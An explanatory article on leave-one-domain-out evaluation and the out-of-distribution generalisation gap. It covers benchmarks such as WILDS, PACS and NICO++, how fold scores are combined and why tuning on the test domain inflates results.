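# Leave-One-Domain-Out Evaluation and the Out-of-Distribution Generalisation Gap

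## What it means to test a recogniser on an unseen distribution

Out-of-distribution evaluation tests a trained model on data from a source that supplied none of its training examples, such as another hospital, camera or website. The ordinary test scores a model on examples set aside at random from the same data as its training examples, so it measures how well the model does on new examples from familiar sources. Models usually do worse on a new source. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation measures that drop by holding each available source out of training in turn and testing on it.

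*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes a benchmark (a shared dataset with fixed scoring rules) for detecting tumours in tissue from a hospital that supplied no training data. The images are small square patches cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The recogniser, or classifier, is a trained model that assigns a label to an input, and here it has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. It learns from about 302,000 patches from three of the hospitals and is tuned on patches from a fourth. The final test uses the fifth hospital, which the researchers picked because its patches looked the least like the others. Accuracy is about 93% on further patches from the training hospitals and about 70% on patches from the fifth.

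A developer who had only the three training hospitals would normally shuffle all the patches, train on most of them and test on the rest. Every hospital stains and scans its tissue in its own way, and shuffling puts each hospital's stain and scanner on both sides of the split in the same proportions. If the model has learned that tumour is a certain shade of purple, that rule also works on the held-back patches, because they have the same shade. Testing on ten times as many patches from these hospitals would estimate accuracy there more precisely but give no information about any other hospital. In this benchmark the held-back patches are closer still to the training data, because they come from the same 30 slides. Koh and colleagues use them only for validation, not for a final test, on the grounds that nobody in practice has labels for randomly scattered patches on a slide but not for the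 patches in between.

### Domains, scores and two kinds of gap

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a single hospital, camera, drawing style or dataset. Domain d has a probability distribution P_d over pairs of an input x and a label y, and the training data come from a mixture of such distributions. Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a distribution outside that mixture.

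The standard way of training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set it out as follows. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. What one would like to minimise is the population risk, the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) over the whole distribution. Nobody has the whole distribution, so ERM minimises the average over the n training examples instead:

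(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

When the examples come from several domains, ERM pools them. Nothing in the sum records which hospital a patch came from.

Accuracy is the share of inputs that get the right label, and error is one minus accuracy. Many classifiers output a score and assign a label such as "tumour" when the score passes a threshold, so their accuracy depends on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but accuracy at the old threshold might fall sharply.

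From here on, the generalisation gap means ID performance minus OOD performance. In learning theory, the same phrase means training performance minus ID test performance, which measures overfitting and involves no change of distribution. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) gives an extreme example of overfitting. Liu and He drew three sets of photographs at random from a single collection and trained a network to name the set each photograph belonged to. With 1,000 photographs per set, the network memorised its training images and scored 100% on them, but it scored about 33% on fresh ones, which is chance. The learning-theory gap was about 67 points, although all the photographs came from the same distribution. The tumour classifier, by contrast, does well on fresh patches from familiar hospitals but not on patches from unfamiliar ones.

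### What can change between domains

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be written as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), and any of these factors can change in a new domain.

Sometimes only the inputs change. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a prostate cancer model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines, which produce different images of the same disease.

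Label frequencies can also change a lot. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 in a third set, from iCAD. A rule that ignored the image and labelled every case malignant would be right for 46% of the Duke cases, 26% of the Emory cases and nearly all of the iCAD cases.

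The third possibility is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the same input should get a different answer. Two health centres with different grading scales will label the same scan differently, and a model that has learned one centre's scale cannot be expected to reproduce the other's. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or re-annotating some of the data. Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, is a synthetic example in which the link between colour and label differs between domains. In the other six image datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled, the domain changes the pictures but probably not which label is right for a given picture.

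Which description fits depends partly on how the labels were produced. Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that the image had been digitally edited and asking whether the label would change. A tumour outline that a radiologist draws on the scan would change, but a biopsy result would not. In the biopsy case the disease produces the image, so it makes sense to suppose that the disease becomes rarer while its appearance stays the same. If the new label frequencies are known, weighting each training example by the ratio of its label's new frequency to its old one corrects for the change. Moving between real institutions seldom changes only how common the disease is. The patients at Emory were also younger than those at Duke, and those in the iCAD set were older.

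### New domains, new proportions and unfamiliar inputs

The test distribution can also differ from the training distribution without containing any new domains. Koh and colleagues separate two settings. In domain generalisation, no data from the test domains are available in training, as with the fifth hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test domain already occurs in the training data and only the proportions differ. For example, one of their text datasets is used to classify online comments as toxic or not, and its groups are comments that mention particular identities, some of them rare. All of these groups appear in training, but a good average can hide a bad result on a small group, so models are scored on their worst group. For unseen domains, the usual score is the average over the test data. Some problems combine both kinds of shift. In their satellite-image task, the test images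 come from later years than the training images but from the same world regions.

OOD generalisation is also a different ability from OOD detection. A tumour classifier generalises if it still labels slides from the fifth hospital correctly. An OOD detector flags slides that look unlike the training data, perhaps so that a pathologist can take over. Even if it worked perfectly and flagged every slide from the fifth hospital, that would not show whether the classifier's labels were right.

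### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The classic demonstration of the problem in image recognition is *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). Torralba and Efros observed that almost no papers at the time reported training on one dataset and testing on another, although most of the datasets were presented as representing the same visual world. They took six datasets with labelled cars and people, trained a standard classifier on each using 500 positive and 2,000 negative images, and tested every classifier on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how consistently a classifier ranks images that contain the object above those that do not.

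| Training set | Car: own test set | Car: mean of the other five | Person: own test set | Person: mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 20.7 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 99.6 | 25.0 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 78.4 | 29.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 43.7 | 23.4 |

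On average, a classifier's score roughly halves when it is tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on, but in two of the "person" rows the score rises. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own people and 76.7 on Caltech-101's, because Caltech-101 is easy. Comparing classifiers on the same test set still shows an advantage for the one trained on that dataset. On ImageNet's people, the five classifiers trained on other datasets averaged 13.1, below the ImageNet classifier's 20.7. A change in score along a row therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the new data are and how hard they are.

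Torralba and Efros suspected several causes: collectors prefer certain scenes, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and labellers disagree about categories. They also tested another possible cause, the "negative set", which is a dataset's sample of everything that is not a car. When they tested on a dataset's own cars but drew the non-cars from all six datasets, car detection on SUN09 fell from 67.6 to 53.8, while on ImageNet, which has more varied negatives, it did not fall. They also found that, for a car detector that has to work on PASCAL, one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example.

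In their best-known experiment, a game called "Name That Dataset", they trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets to guess which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, where chance is 8%. When the images were cropped to show only cars, a classifier choosing between five datasets was still right 61% of the time, where chance is 20%. The cars themselves differed between datasets. Caltech's were mostly shown side-on, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

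Modern networks can tell apart even the huge image collections gathered from the web since then. Liu and He repeated the game with three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, and a network classified 84.7% of held-out images correctly, against a chance level of 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. With six datasets, the network's accuracy was still 69.2%. Blurring the images, adding noise or shrinking them lowered the accuracy but left it far above chance, and Liu and He concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces of image processing.

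Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that conclusion. The collections differ in the typical size of their original images, and resizing everything to a common format leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. Shrinking all images to a smaller common size and then enlarging them lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. Networks trained for the game also sorted meaningless computer-generated textures by size. Of 1,000 textures at a size typical of DataComp, each network assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Grouping the images by content, without using the dataset labels, matched the true sources only 47% of the time.

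The evidence on resizing is strong. The 47% is weaker evidence that the contents hardly differ, because unsupervised grouping sorts images by whatever varies most among them and can miss a smaller but consistent difference. A linear classifier trained with the dataset labels got 67% from the same features. It is still unclear how much of the signature comes from content and how much from processing.

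Even if a collection has a recognisable signature, a model trained for another task may not use it. Liu and He checked whether performance drops by training networks to learn general image features from one collection and testing them on the others. On every collection, the network trained on that collection did best. Similarly, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models that turn tissue images into numerical features, and in most of them the features grouped by medical centre more clearly than by biological class.

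### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In an example from Torralba and Efros, nearly every photograph of a boat has water in it, so a classifier can find boats by finding water, unless the training set also has many photographs of rivers and lakes without boats.

A shortcut can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half the slides in a training set contain tumour. Hospital A, which uses a pink stain, supplies 95% of the tumour slides, and hospital B, which uses a blue stain, supplies 95% of the healthy ones. A model that relies on tissue features is right 85% of the time at any hospital. A model that relies only on stain colour is right 95% of the time on slides from A and B, including those held out at random, and ERM will favour it because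 its average error is lower. At hospital C, every slide is pink and half contain tumour, so the stain model labels them all as tumour and is right 50% of the time. It therefore scores 10 points higher than the tissue model in-distribution and 35 points lower out-of-distribution, but a developer comparing the two on a random split would choose the stain model.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on real slides of skin, breast and lung tumours, using two hospitals per dataset. They varied the association between label and hospital in the training set from none to perfect, while keeping the number of slides constant. In the test set, label and hospital were always unrelated. As the association grew, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) fell across models and datasets, in most cases substantially.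 Two of the six pretrained feature extractors, CONCH and KEEP, held up well on one of the breast cancer datasets even when the association was strongest. With a perfect association, no training slide separates disease from hospital, so these extractors presumably held up because of features they learned in pretraining. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for hospital differences, made the overall result worse in 34 of 48 configurations. Both hospitals appear in both the training and test sets, so strictly the experiment tests a change of proportions rather than an unseen domain.

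Not every loss at a new hospital comes from such a blunt shortcut. In the Dutch benchmark, Koh and colleagues balanced the patches so that half of those from each hospital contain tumour. Knowing the hospital therefore doesn't help in guessing the label, so the loss at the fifth hospital must have another cause. The most likely cause is that tumour looks different under a different stain, since earlier work on similar slides found that staining was the main difference between hospitals.

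## How leave-one-domain-out evaluation works

Leave-one-domain-out evaluation is a form of cross-validation. In ordinary K-fold cross-validation, a developer splits the examples at random into K parts, called folds, trains on all but one of them, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation uses whole domains as the parts, so no training example comes from the test hospital or camera. For domains D_1 to D_K, the steps are:

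1. Set domain D_k aside.
2. Train a new model on the other K − 1 domains, without using D_k for any choice about the model (a later section covers tuning).
3. Measure the model's accuracy on D_k.
4. Repeat for every k from 1 to K.
5. Average the K accuracies.

As a formula, the estimate is

(1/K) · Σ_k Acc(f₋ₖ, D_k)

where f₋ₖ is the model trained without domain k. The cost is at least K trainings and usually many more. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 hyperparameter settings for each held-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, which comes to 240 networks for one algorithm on a dataset with four domains.

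Developers usually don't deploy any of these models. If they are happy with the result, they train a final model on all K domains, which leaves no unseen domain to test it on. The average therefore describes a way of training rather than a particular model. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) similarly says that cross-validation in general estimates an algorithm's average error over random training sets of a certain size.

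### What the average estimates

The average is informative about new domains only if they resemble the old ones. The usual way to make this precise is to treat domains as random draws from a common population. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a draw from a "meta-distribution" that fixes each domain's distribution P_d and sample size, after which the examples are drawn independently from P_d. If the K observed domains and the next one all arise in this way, each held-out domain can stand in for a new one, and the formula above is an unbiased estimate of the expected accuracy on a new domain of a model trained on K − 1 domains.

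The final model is trained on all K domains, while each model in the evaluation is trained on K − 1. In ordinary cross-validation, accuracy generally improves with more training data, so the estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic. A leave-one-domain-out estimate is likely to be pessimistic for the same reason, especially when K is small and each fold leaves out a quarter or a third of the domains, but extra domains do not always help. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) added source domains while keeping the training budget fixed, and found that accuracy on the unseen domain rose and then fell. *REVELIO* (2025), a study of models that estimate how much load a task puts on a person, found that training on several domains was significantly better than single-source training in only one of eight comparisons.

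### A worked example

PACS is a set of 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains: art, cartoons, photos and sketches. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results on it for nine algorithms, all using a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the results for three of them. CORAL adds a penalty to ordinary training that pushes the network's features towards the same mean and covariance in every training domain. C-DANN trains the features so that a second network cannot use them to predict which domain an image came from. The last three rows can be calculated from the rows above them.

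| Held-out domain | ERM | CORAL | C-DANN | ERM minus CORAL | ERM minus C-DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 88.1 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Cartoon | 78.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Photo | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sketch | 79.1 | 79.4 | 71.8 | −0.3 | 7.3 |
| Mean | 85.7 | 86.0 | 82.8 | −0.2 | 2.9 |
| Standard deviation across domains | 9.2 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Standard error of the mean | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

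For ERM, the four accuracies differ from their mean by 2.35, −7.75, 12.05 and −6.65 points. The squares of these differences add up to about 255. Dividing by K − 1 = 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 9.2 points, and dividing that by √4 gives a standard error of 4.6.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 85.7 ± 0.5. This much smaller error comes from repeating the study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, always on the same four domains. The 0.5 therefore measures how far the result might move if the experiment were rerun on PACS, whereas the 4.6 roughly measures how far it might move with four other domains from the same population, if such a population exists.

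Four scores are very few for estimating a spread. The usual 95% interval for a mean of four values extends 3.18 standard errors on either side, which here gives a range from 71% to just over 100%. The corresponding margin for accuracy on one further domain, rather than the average over all possible domains, is about 33 points either way. Both intervals also depend on accuracies following a bell-shaped distribution, and four values are too few to check that.

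Andrews and colleagues derive a guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a researcher has n domains, trains on r of them at a time, and records the error for every possible combination of training domains and test domain. The probability that the error on a new domain will be no larger than the largest recorded error is at least (n − r)/(n + 1). For PACS, with n = 4 and r = 3, this is one in five. The true probability may be much higher, but no higher value can be guaranteed with four domains split this way. Adding domains doesn't help if the researcher still trains on all but one, because the bound is then 1/(n + 1). With 44 domains and one training domain at a time, the bound would be 43/45, or about 96%, but it would apply to a model trained on only one domain.

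More images per domain would not help much either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on 80% of each held-out domain, about 2,000 images on average, which gives a sampling error of about 0.8 points at 85% accuracy. Andrews and colleagues note that adding observations per domain also changes the quantity under study, because the models themselves become better estimated, while adding domains makes the estimate more precise without changing that quantity.

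### Why the folds are not independent

The standard error of 4.6 treats the four accuracies as independent, but they are not. With K folds of equal size, any two training sets share a proportion (K − 2)/(K − 1) of their data, as *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) notes. In PACS, any two of the four models share two of their three training domains. Each domain is the test set in one fold and part of the training set in the other three, so if the photos happened to be unusually good training material, they would raise three of the four scores.

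A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let every fold's accuracy have variance σ², and let every pair of folds have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/K) · (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

while the calculation from the observed spread gives (σ²/K) · (1 − ρ) on average. With K = 4 and a correlation of only 0.2, the true variance is twice the calculated one, and a standard error of 4.6 should be about 6.5. The difficulty is that one run of the procedure gives no good estimate of ρ. Bengio and Grandvalet concluded in 2004 that K-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimator of its own variance, a result that *On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* (2019) cites against the habit of calculating error bars from the folds as if they were unrelated.

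Simulations of ordinary cross-validation show the same problem. *Validating the Validation* (2019) reports that error bars calculated across folds were often too narrow in an experiment on artificial data with a true AUC of 0.75. *Cross-validation* (2021) found that the simplest confidence intervals, which use the spread of the errors on individual examples, are also too narrow on average. In both cases the folds were random parts of one distribution. There is no reason to expect the problem to disappear when the folds are domains, but the strength of the correlation will differ between benchmarks.

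*REVELIO* reports 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resamples participants, keeping each person's measurements together. These intervals show how much the result would change with other people doing the same four tasks, but not with a fifth task. That limit matters because the results differed so much between tasks. Removing the target domain from training lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.09 on a memory task and two video games, but by 0.47 to 0.48 on a driving task. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the models trained without driving data scored at most about 0.53 on driving, hardly better than guessing.

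### Comparing two methods

Comparisons between methods are often much less noisy than the scores themselves. Photos are easy and sketches are hard for all three algorithms in the table, so subtracting one algorithm's score from another's on the same domain removes most of the variation due to difficulty. ERM's accuracy has a standard deviation of 9.2 points across domains, but the difference between ERM and CORAL has a standard deviation of only 0.7. CORAL's average advantage of about 0.2 points is still smaller than its standard error of 0.4.

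Pairing helps less when two methods respond differently to the domains. ERM beats C-DANN by 2.9 points on average, but most of that difference comes from the sketches, and C-DANN is slightly ahead on cartoons. The average difference is about 1.7 times its standard error of 1.8 points, and with four domains this ratio would have to exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing also does not remove the overlap between training sets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* describes a corrected test by Nadeau and Bengio that increases the variance estimate to account for the overlap, though it was designed for repeated random splits.

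### Combining the folds

The full result is the K separate scores, and their average can hide large differences between them. On DomainNet, a set of 345 object classes in six visual styles, ERM averages 41.2%, but its accuracy is 60.6% on photographs, 58.4% on clip art, 49.7% on sketches, 46.3% on paintings, 19.2% on infographics and 12.8% on quick line drawings.

Colored MNIST, the set of tinted digits, is a more extreme case. ERM scores 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% on its three domains. In the third, the relationship between colour and label is reversed, so a model that has learned the colour rule from the other two is wrong nine times out of ten. The average is 52.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

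The plain average, or macro average, gives every domain the same weight however many examples it has. It is the natural choice when the next domain could be any member of the population. A size-weighted average weights each domain's accuracy by its number of examples, which gives the share of all held-out examples that were labelled correctly. It suits a system whose future inputs will come from the domains in the same proportions as in the evaluation data.

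The size-weighted average and the macro average can differ in either direction. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts, texts meant to make a language model do something it should not, on 17 datasets of between 400 and 15,000 examples. The main detector's size-weighted average was 81.8% and its macro average was 80.6%. Another detector had a lower size-weighted average (74.5%) than macro average (76.4%), largely because it was right on only 26% of the biggest dataset.

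A third option is to report the score on the worst domain, which is 78.0% for ERM on PACS. This is the relevant number for someone who needs the system to work everywhere, but it depends heavily on one fold. A benchmark with more domains has more chances of a very low score, although each model also has more domains to learn from. Worst-domain scores from benchmarks with four and twenty domains are therefore not comparable.

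### Pooling and the AUC

The last way to combine folds is to pool all held-out predictions and calculate a single score from them. This gives exactly the size-weighted average for accuracy, but a different quantity for the AUC.

Researchers often pool predictions across datasets because they can't compute an AUC for each one. The AUC compares the scores of positive and negative examples, so it is undefined on a dataset that contains only one class. Of Fomin's 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, which leaves six where an AUC can be computed. Accuracy can still be computed on the other eleven, as the share of attacks caught or of harmless prompts let through. Fomin therefore reports accuracy for every dataset and one AUC for the pooled predictions.

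The pooled list contains scores from K different classifiers. When the calculation compares a positive from dataset A with a negative from dataset B, the positive's score comes from a model that never trained on A and the negative's from a model that never trained on B, so the two scores may not be on the same scale.

Pooling scores across folds can make the AUC too low. Suppose that in one fold all negatives score 0.1 and all positives 0.3, and in another all negatives score 0.6 and all positives 0.9. Each classifier ranks its held-out domain perfectly, with an AUC of 1. If the four groups are the same size, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because the first domain's positives score below the second domain's negatives.

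The pooled AUC can also be too high. Suppose one domain is 90% positive and every example in it scores 0.8, while another of the same size is 10% positive and every example scores 0.2. Neither classifier separates positives from negatives within its domain, so each has an AUC of 0.5, but the pooled AUC is 0.90. Whether that counts as an error depends on the use. Scoring one source higher than another helps a filter for a mixed stream of inputs, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which of its own patients to examine first.

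Holding data out can also shift the scores in a systematic way. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the case where each fold is a single example. If N examples have an average label μ, then removing example j leaves a training set with average label

(μN − y_j)/(N − 1)

Holding out a positive example lowers the average of the training labels, and holding out a negative one raises it. Many models predict something close to this average when unsure, so they score held-out positives slightly lower than held-out negatives. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. The effect shrinks as folds grow. A dummy predictor built to exploit it, which returns the training average with a minus sign, gets a perfect AUC when one example is held out and about 0.55 when 100 of 250 to 300 are held out.

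Domains can differ far more in their labels than the random folds that Austin and colleagues studied. Fomin's largest dataset is 95% malicious, and holding it out lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to about 39%. A model trained on the remaining data would tend to give lower scores, while its test set would consist almost entirely of attacks. Fomin weights the two classes equally in training, which should remove much of this effect. Austin and colleagues instead drop training examples until the training set has the same class balance in every fold. If each domain has both classes, one can also calculate the AUC within each fold and average the results, which avoids comparing scores from different classifiers.

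Forman and Scholz found in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that papers and software packages combine AUCs and similar scores across folds in incompatible ways, usually without discussing it. An average AUC from one paper and a pooled AUC from another may not be comparable even if the data and models are the same.

### Other ways to split by domain

The choice of what to leave out determines what the score measures. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation treats each dataset as a domain, so its score measures performance on data that somebody else collected. *WaveRNet* (2026), for example, presents a system that traces blood vessels in retinal images. The system is trained on three public datasets and scored on a fourth. Two datasets may differ in cameras, patients and annotators at once, so the score alone cannot show which of these caused a drop in performance.

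Leave-one-category-out evaluation removes every dataset of one kind together. Fomin used both this procedure and one that holds out a single dataset at a time. AdvBench and HarmBench are two collections of openly harmful requests. The detector classified 71.1% of their prompts correctly when only one collection was held out at a time, and 44.6% when both were. It was trained on a similar collection only in the first test, so the first result is relevant to new examples of familiar attacks and the second to a new type of attack. For most other categories the difference was small, and accuracy on one dataset of malicious emails rose by 9.9 points when the related datasets were also removed from training.

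A split can also hold out too little data to answer the question. *REVELIO* includes a test on people who were not in the training data, but other people doing the same task were, so the test measures transfer to new participants. To test transfer to a new task, the researchers had to remove all data from that task, and for the memory task they removed the entire study.

Some benchmarks fix the held-out domains. The Dutch tumour benchmark, for example, always tests on the same fifth hospital. A fixed split needs only one training run per method, lets research groups compare results directly, and allows the designers to pick a hard or important domain. But the score measures performance only at that hospital, which the designers chose for being unusual, so it is weak evidence of how well a method would do at the average hospital.

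At the other extreme, a researcher trains on one domain and tests on another, as Torralba and Efros did with their six datasets. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), which studies models that predict the steps of a plan, uses both this design and leave-one-domain-out with nine domains. Training on one domain shows how well a model transfers from a single source, and training on eight shows whether variety helps with the ninth. The paper ranks the leave-one-out test as the hardest of its six. This is surprising because, for any given test domain, the eight training domains include the one that the single-source design would use.

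### NICO++ and testing on several domains at once

In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues call leave-one-out "a compromise due to the limited number of domains". PACS and two other common benchmarks have four domains each, and DomainNet has six. With so few, researchers keep as many as possible for training and test each model on only one new domain, whereas a model in real use may encounter many. The spread of the K scores is also hard to interpret, because each score comes from a model trained on different data. If accuracy is 98% on photos and 79% on sketches, part of the difference may arise because only the model tested on sketches had photos in its training data.

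NICO++ was built to include more domains than earlier datasets. It has about 232,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object, such as dogs, trains and umbrellas. Its domains are the contexts in which the objects appear, rather than drawing styles. Ten contexts, including grass, water, autumn and dim light, occur with every kind of object, and each kind has ten further contexts of its own. The standard test uses the six common domains that are publicly available. In each run, a model trains on four domains and is tested on the other two, so three runs are enough to test on all six.

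| Training domains | Test domains | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dim, grass, outdoor, water | Autumn / rock | 81.9 / 79.8 |
| Autumn, rock, outdoor, water | Dim / grass | 72.4 / 82.3 |
| Autumn, rock, dim, grass | Outdoor / water | 76.8 / 71.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report three summaries: the macro average (77.4% for ERM), the size-weighted average (77.1%) and the standard deviation across domains (4.4 points, or 4.8 with their printed formula, which divides by K − 1). They consider the standard deviation meaningful only when the training domains stay fixed while the test domains vary. Their standard test only partly meets this condition, since the six scores come from three models. Scores in the same row of the table come from one model, so differences in training data cannot explain why the second model is about ten points worse in dim light than on grass. The drawback of testing each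 model on two domains is that it trains on only four of the six, whereas leave-one-out would allow five.

Results on NICO++ also vary less between runs. Across three random seeds, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, against 0.82 on PACS. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to labels having more consistent meanings across domains, but NICO++ is more than twenty times as large as PACS, which could also reduce the variation.

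They argue more generally that test domains should have very different images but the same labelling rule. They measure differences in labelling by how often the correct rules for two domains conflict. Because the true rules are unknown, they substitute a model trained on each domain. NICO++ scores 0.19 on this measure, PACS 0.54 and DomainNet 0.61. If a model trained on photos fails on sketches, the measure counts a conflict over labels, although a person would give a sketched dog and a photographed dog the same label. The high figure for PACS probably reflects poor transfer more than real differences in labelling.

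### What counts as a domain

Researchers must choose the domains before using any of these procedures, and that choice determines what is being estimated. Andrews and colleagues give the example of experiments from several papers, each run at several sites. If each site is a domain, the estimate is for a new site, which may belong to a paper already in the data. If each paper is a domain, the estimate is for a new paper with its own sites. Their data on how people value lotteries came from 44 groups of subjects, 30 of them in a single paper. They ran the analysis both ways and got similar results, though the results could differ on other data.

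Domains that nearly duplicate each other make the test easy. In Rotated MNIST, each domain is a set of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. ERM gets about 99% on the four middle angles, where the training set includes digits rotated slightly less and slightly more. It gets 95.6% and 96.7% at 0 and 75 degrees, which have a neighbouring angle on only one side. The usual version of the dataset was even easier because it used the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so each test digit also appeared in the training set at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as a leak and used different digits for each angle.

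Overlap between text datasets can be harder to see. Fomin merged two datasets of attempts to extract a password because they used the same system prompt (the standing instructions to the language model). Fomin then searched for copies and found that 10.5% of the examples, all of them harmless prompts, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Holding out a dataset does not eliminate this leak, contrary to what Fomin writes, because the copy in the other dataset stays in the training set. The scores on harmless prompts may therefore be a little too high.

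Even without copies, the domains of a benchmark can be more similar to each other than to anything outside it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) compared pairs of domains from standard benchmarks, using a network that estimates how unfamiliar an input is, and found that domains from the same benchmark clustered together strongly. Leaving one out then tests a smaller change than a new data source would bring.

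If the domains are unrepresentative, the score may be accurate but irrelevant to the intended use. For example, it is hard to say what population art, cartoons, photos and sketches could be a random sample of, or what a fifth draw would be. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether we should expect a network trained on photos to recognise cartoons, and point out that someone who needed a cartoon classifier would simply label some cartoons. They suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic domains. Those populations are easier to imagine, but the samples are still seldom random, since the hospitals that share data may be larger or better equipped than those that do not.

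Andrews and colleagues calculate how much their guarantee weakens when the new domain comes from a different population. Suppose any given kind of domain is at most Γ times more or less common in that population than in the one that produced the observed domains. The lower bound then becomes (n − r)/(n + Γ²). With 44 domains and one training domain at a time, it falls from 96% at Γ = 1 to 81% at Γ = 3 and 30% at Γ = 10. The observed domains give no direct information about Γ, so the researcher has to judge it from knowledge of how the data were collected.

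## Tuning a model without looking at the held-out domain

Model selection is the choice of a network's architecture, its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, and the checkpoint to use. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Developers normally make these choices with a validation set, which contains labelled examples that come from the same distribution as the test data but are not used for training. The setting that does best on the validation set usually does well on the test set too.

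In leave-one-domain-out evaluation, researchers have no validation data that resembles the test hospital's, because the only such labelled examples come from that hospital and are off limits. The training hospitals can supply validation data, but the settings that work best on it may work poorly elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed the literature and found that some papers relied on heuristics nobody had studied properly, while others did not say how they had chosen hyperparameters. Readers of those papers could not rule out that the researchers had used the test data.

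No rule that selects a checkpoint using only the training domains can work for every possible test domain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. Take two checkpoints that give different labels to some input x, and two possible test domains in which every example is x. The first checkpoint's label is correct in one domain, and the second's is correct in the other. The training domains are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only them cannot pick the right checkpoint in both. Every selection method therefore needs an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

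### What tuning on the test domain does to the score

Suppose a developer trains 20 configurations whose accuracies on the held-out domain follow a bell curve around 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Picking one without information about the held-out domain gives 70% on average. Reporting the best of the 20 gives about 73.7%, and the best of 100 about 75%. If all the configurations score 90% in-distribution, reporting the best of 20 shrinks the gap from 20 points to about 16, although the developer has not found a better way of training.

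Some of this increase is luck if the developer chooses the model and scores it on the same images. The rest would carry over to fresh images from that domain. But the developer needed labels from the domain to find that model, so the score overestimates performance at a new hospital that has supplied no labels.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this practice oracle selection, and they measured its effect with DomainBed, their software for comparing methods under equal conditions. One of its datasets, Terra Incognita, contains camera-trap photographs of wild animals at four locations. In the ICLR 2021 version of the study, oracle selection raises ERM's accuracy on this dataset from 46.1% to 53.0%. They chose the model using a random 20% of the test location's images and scored it on the other 80%, so probably little of the difference comes from picking a model that happened to do well on the scored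 images.

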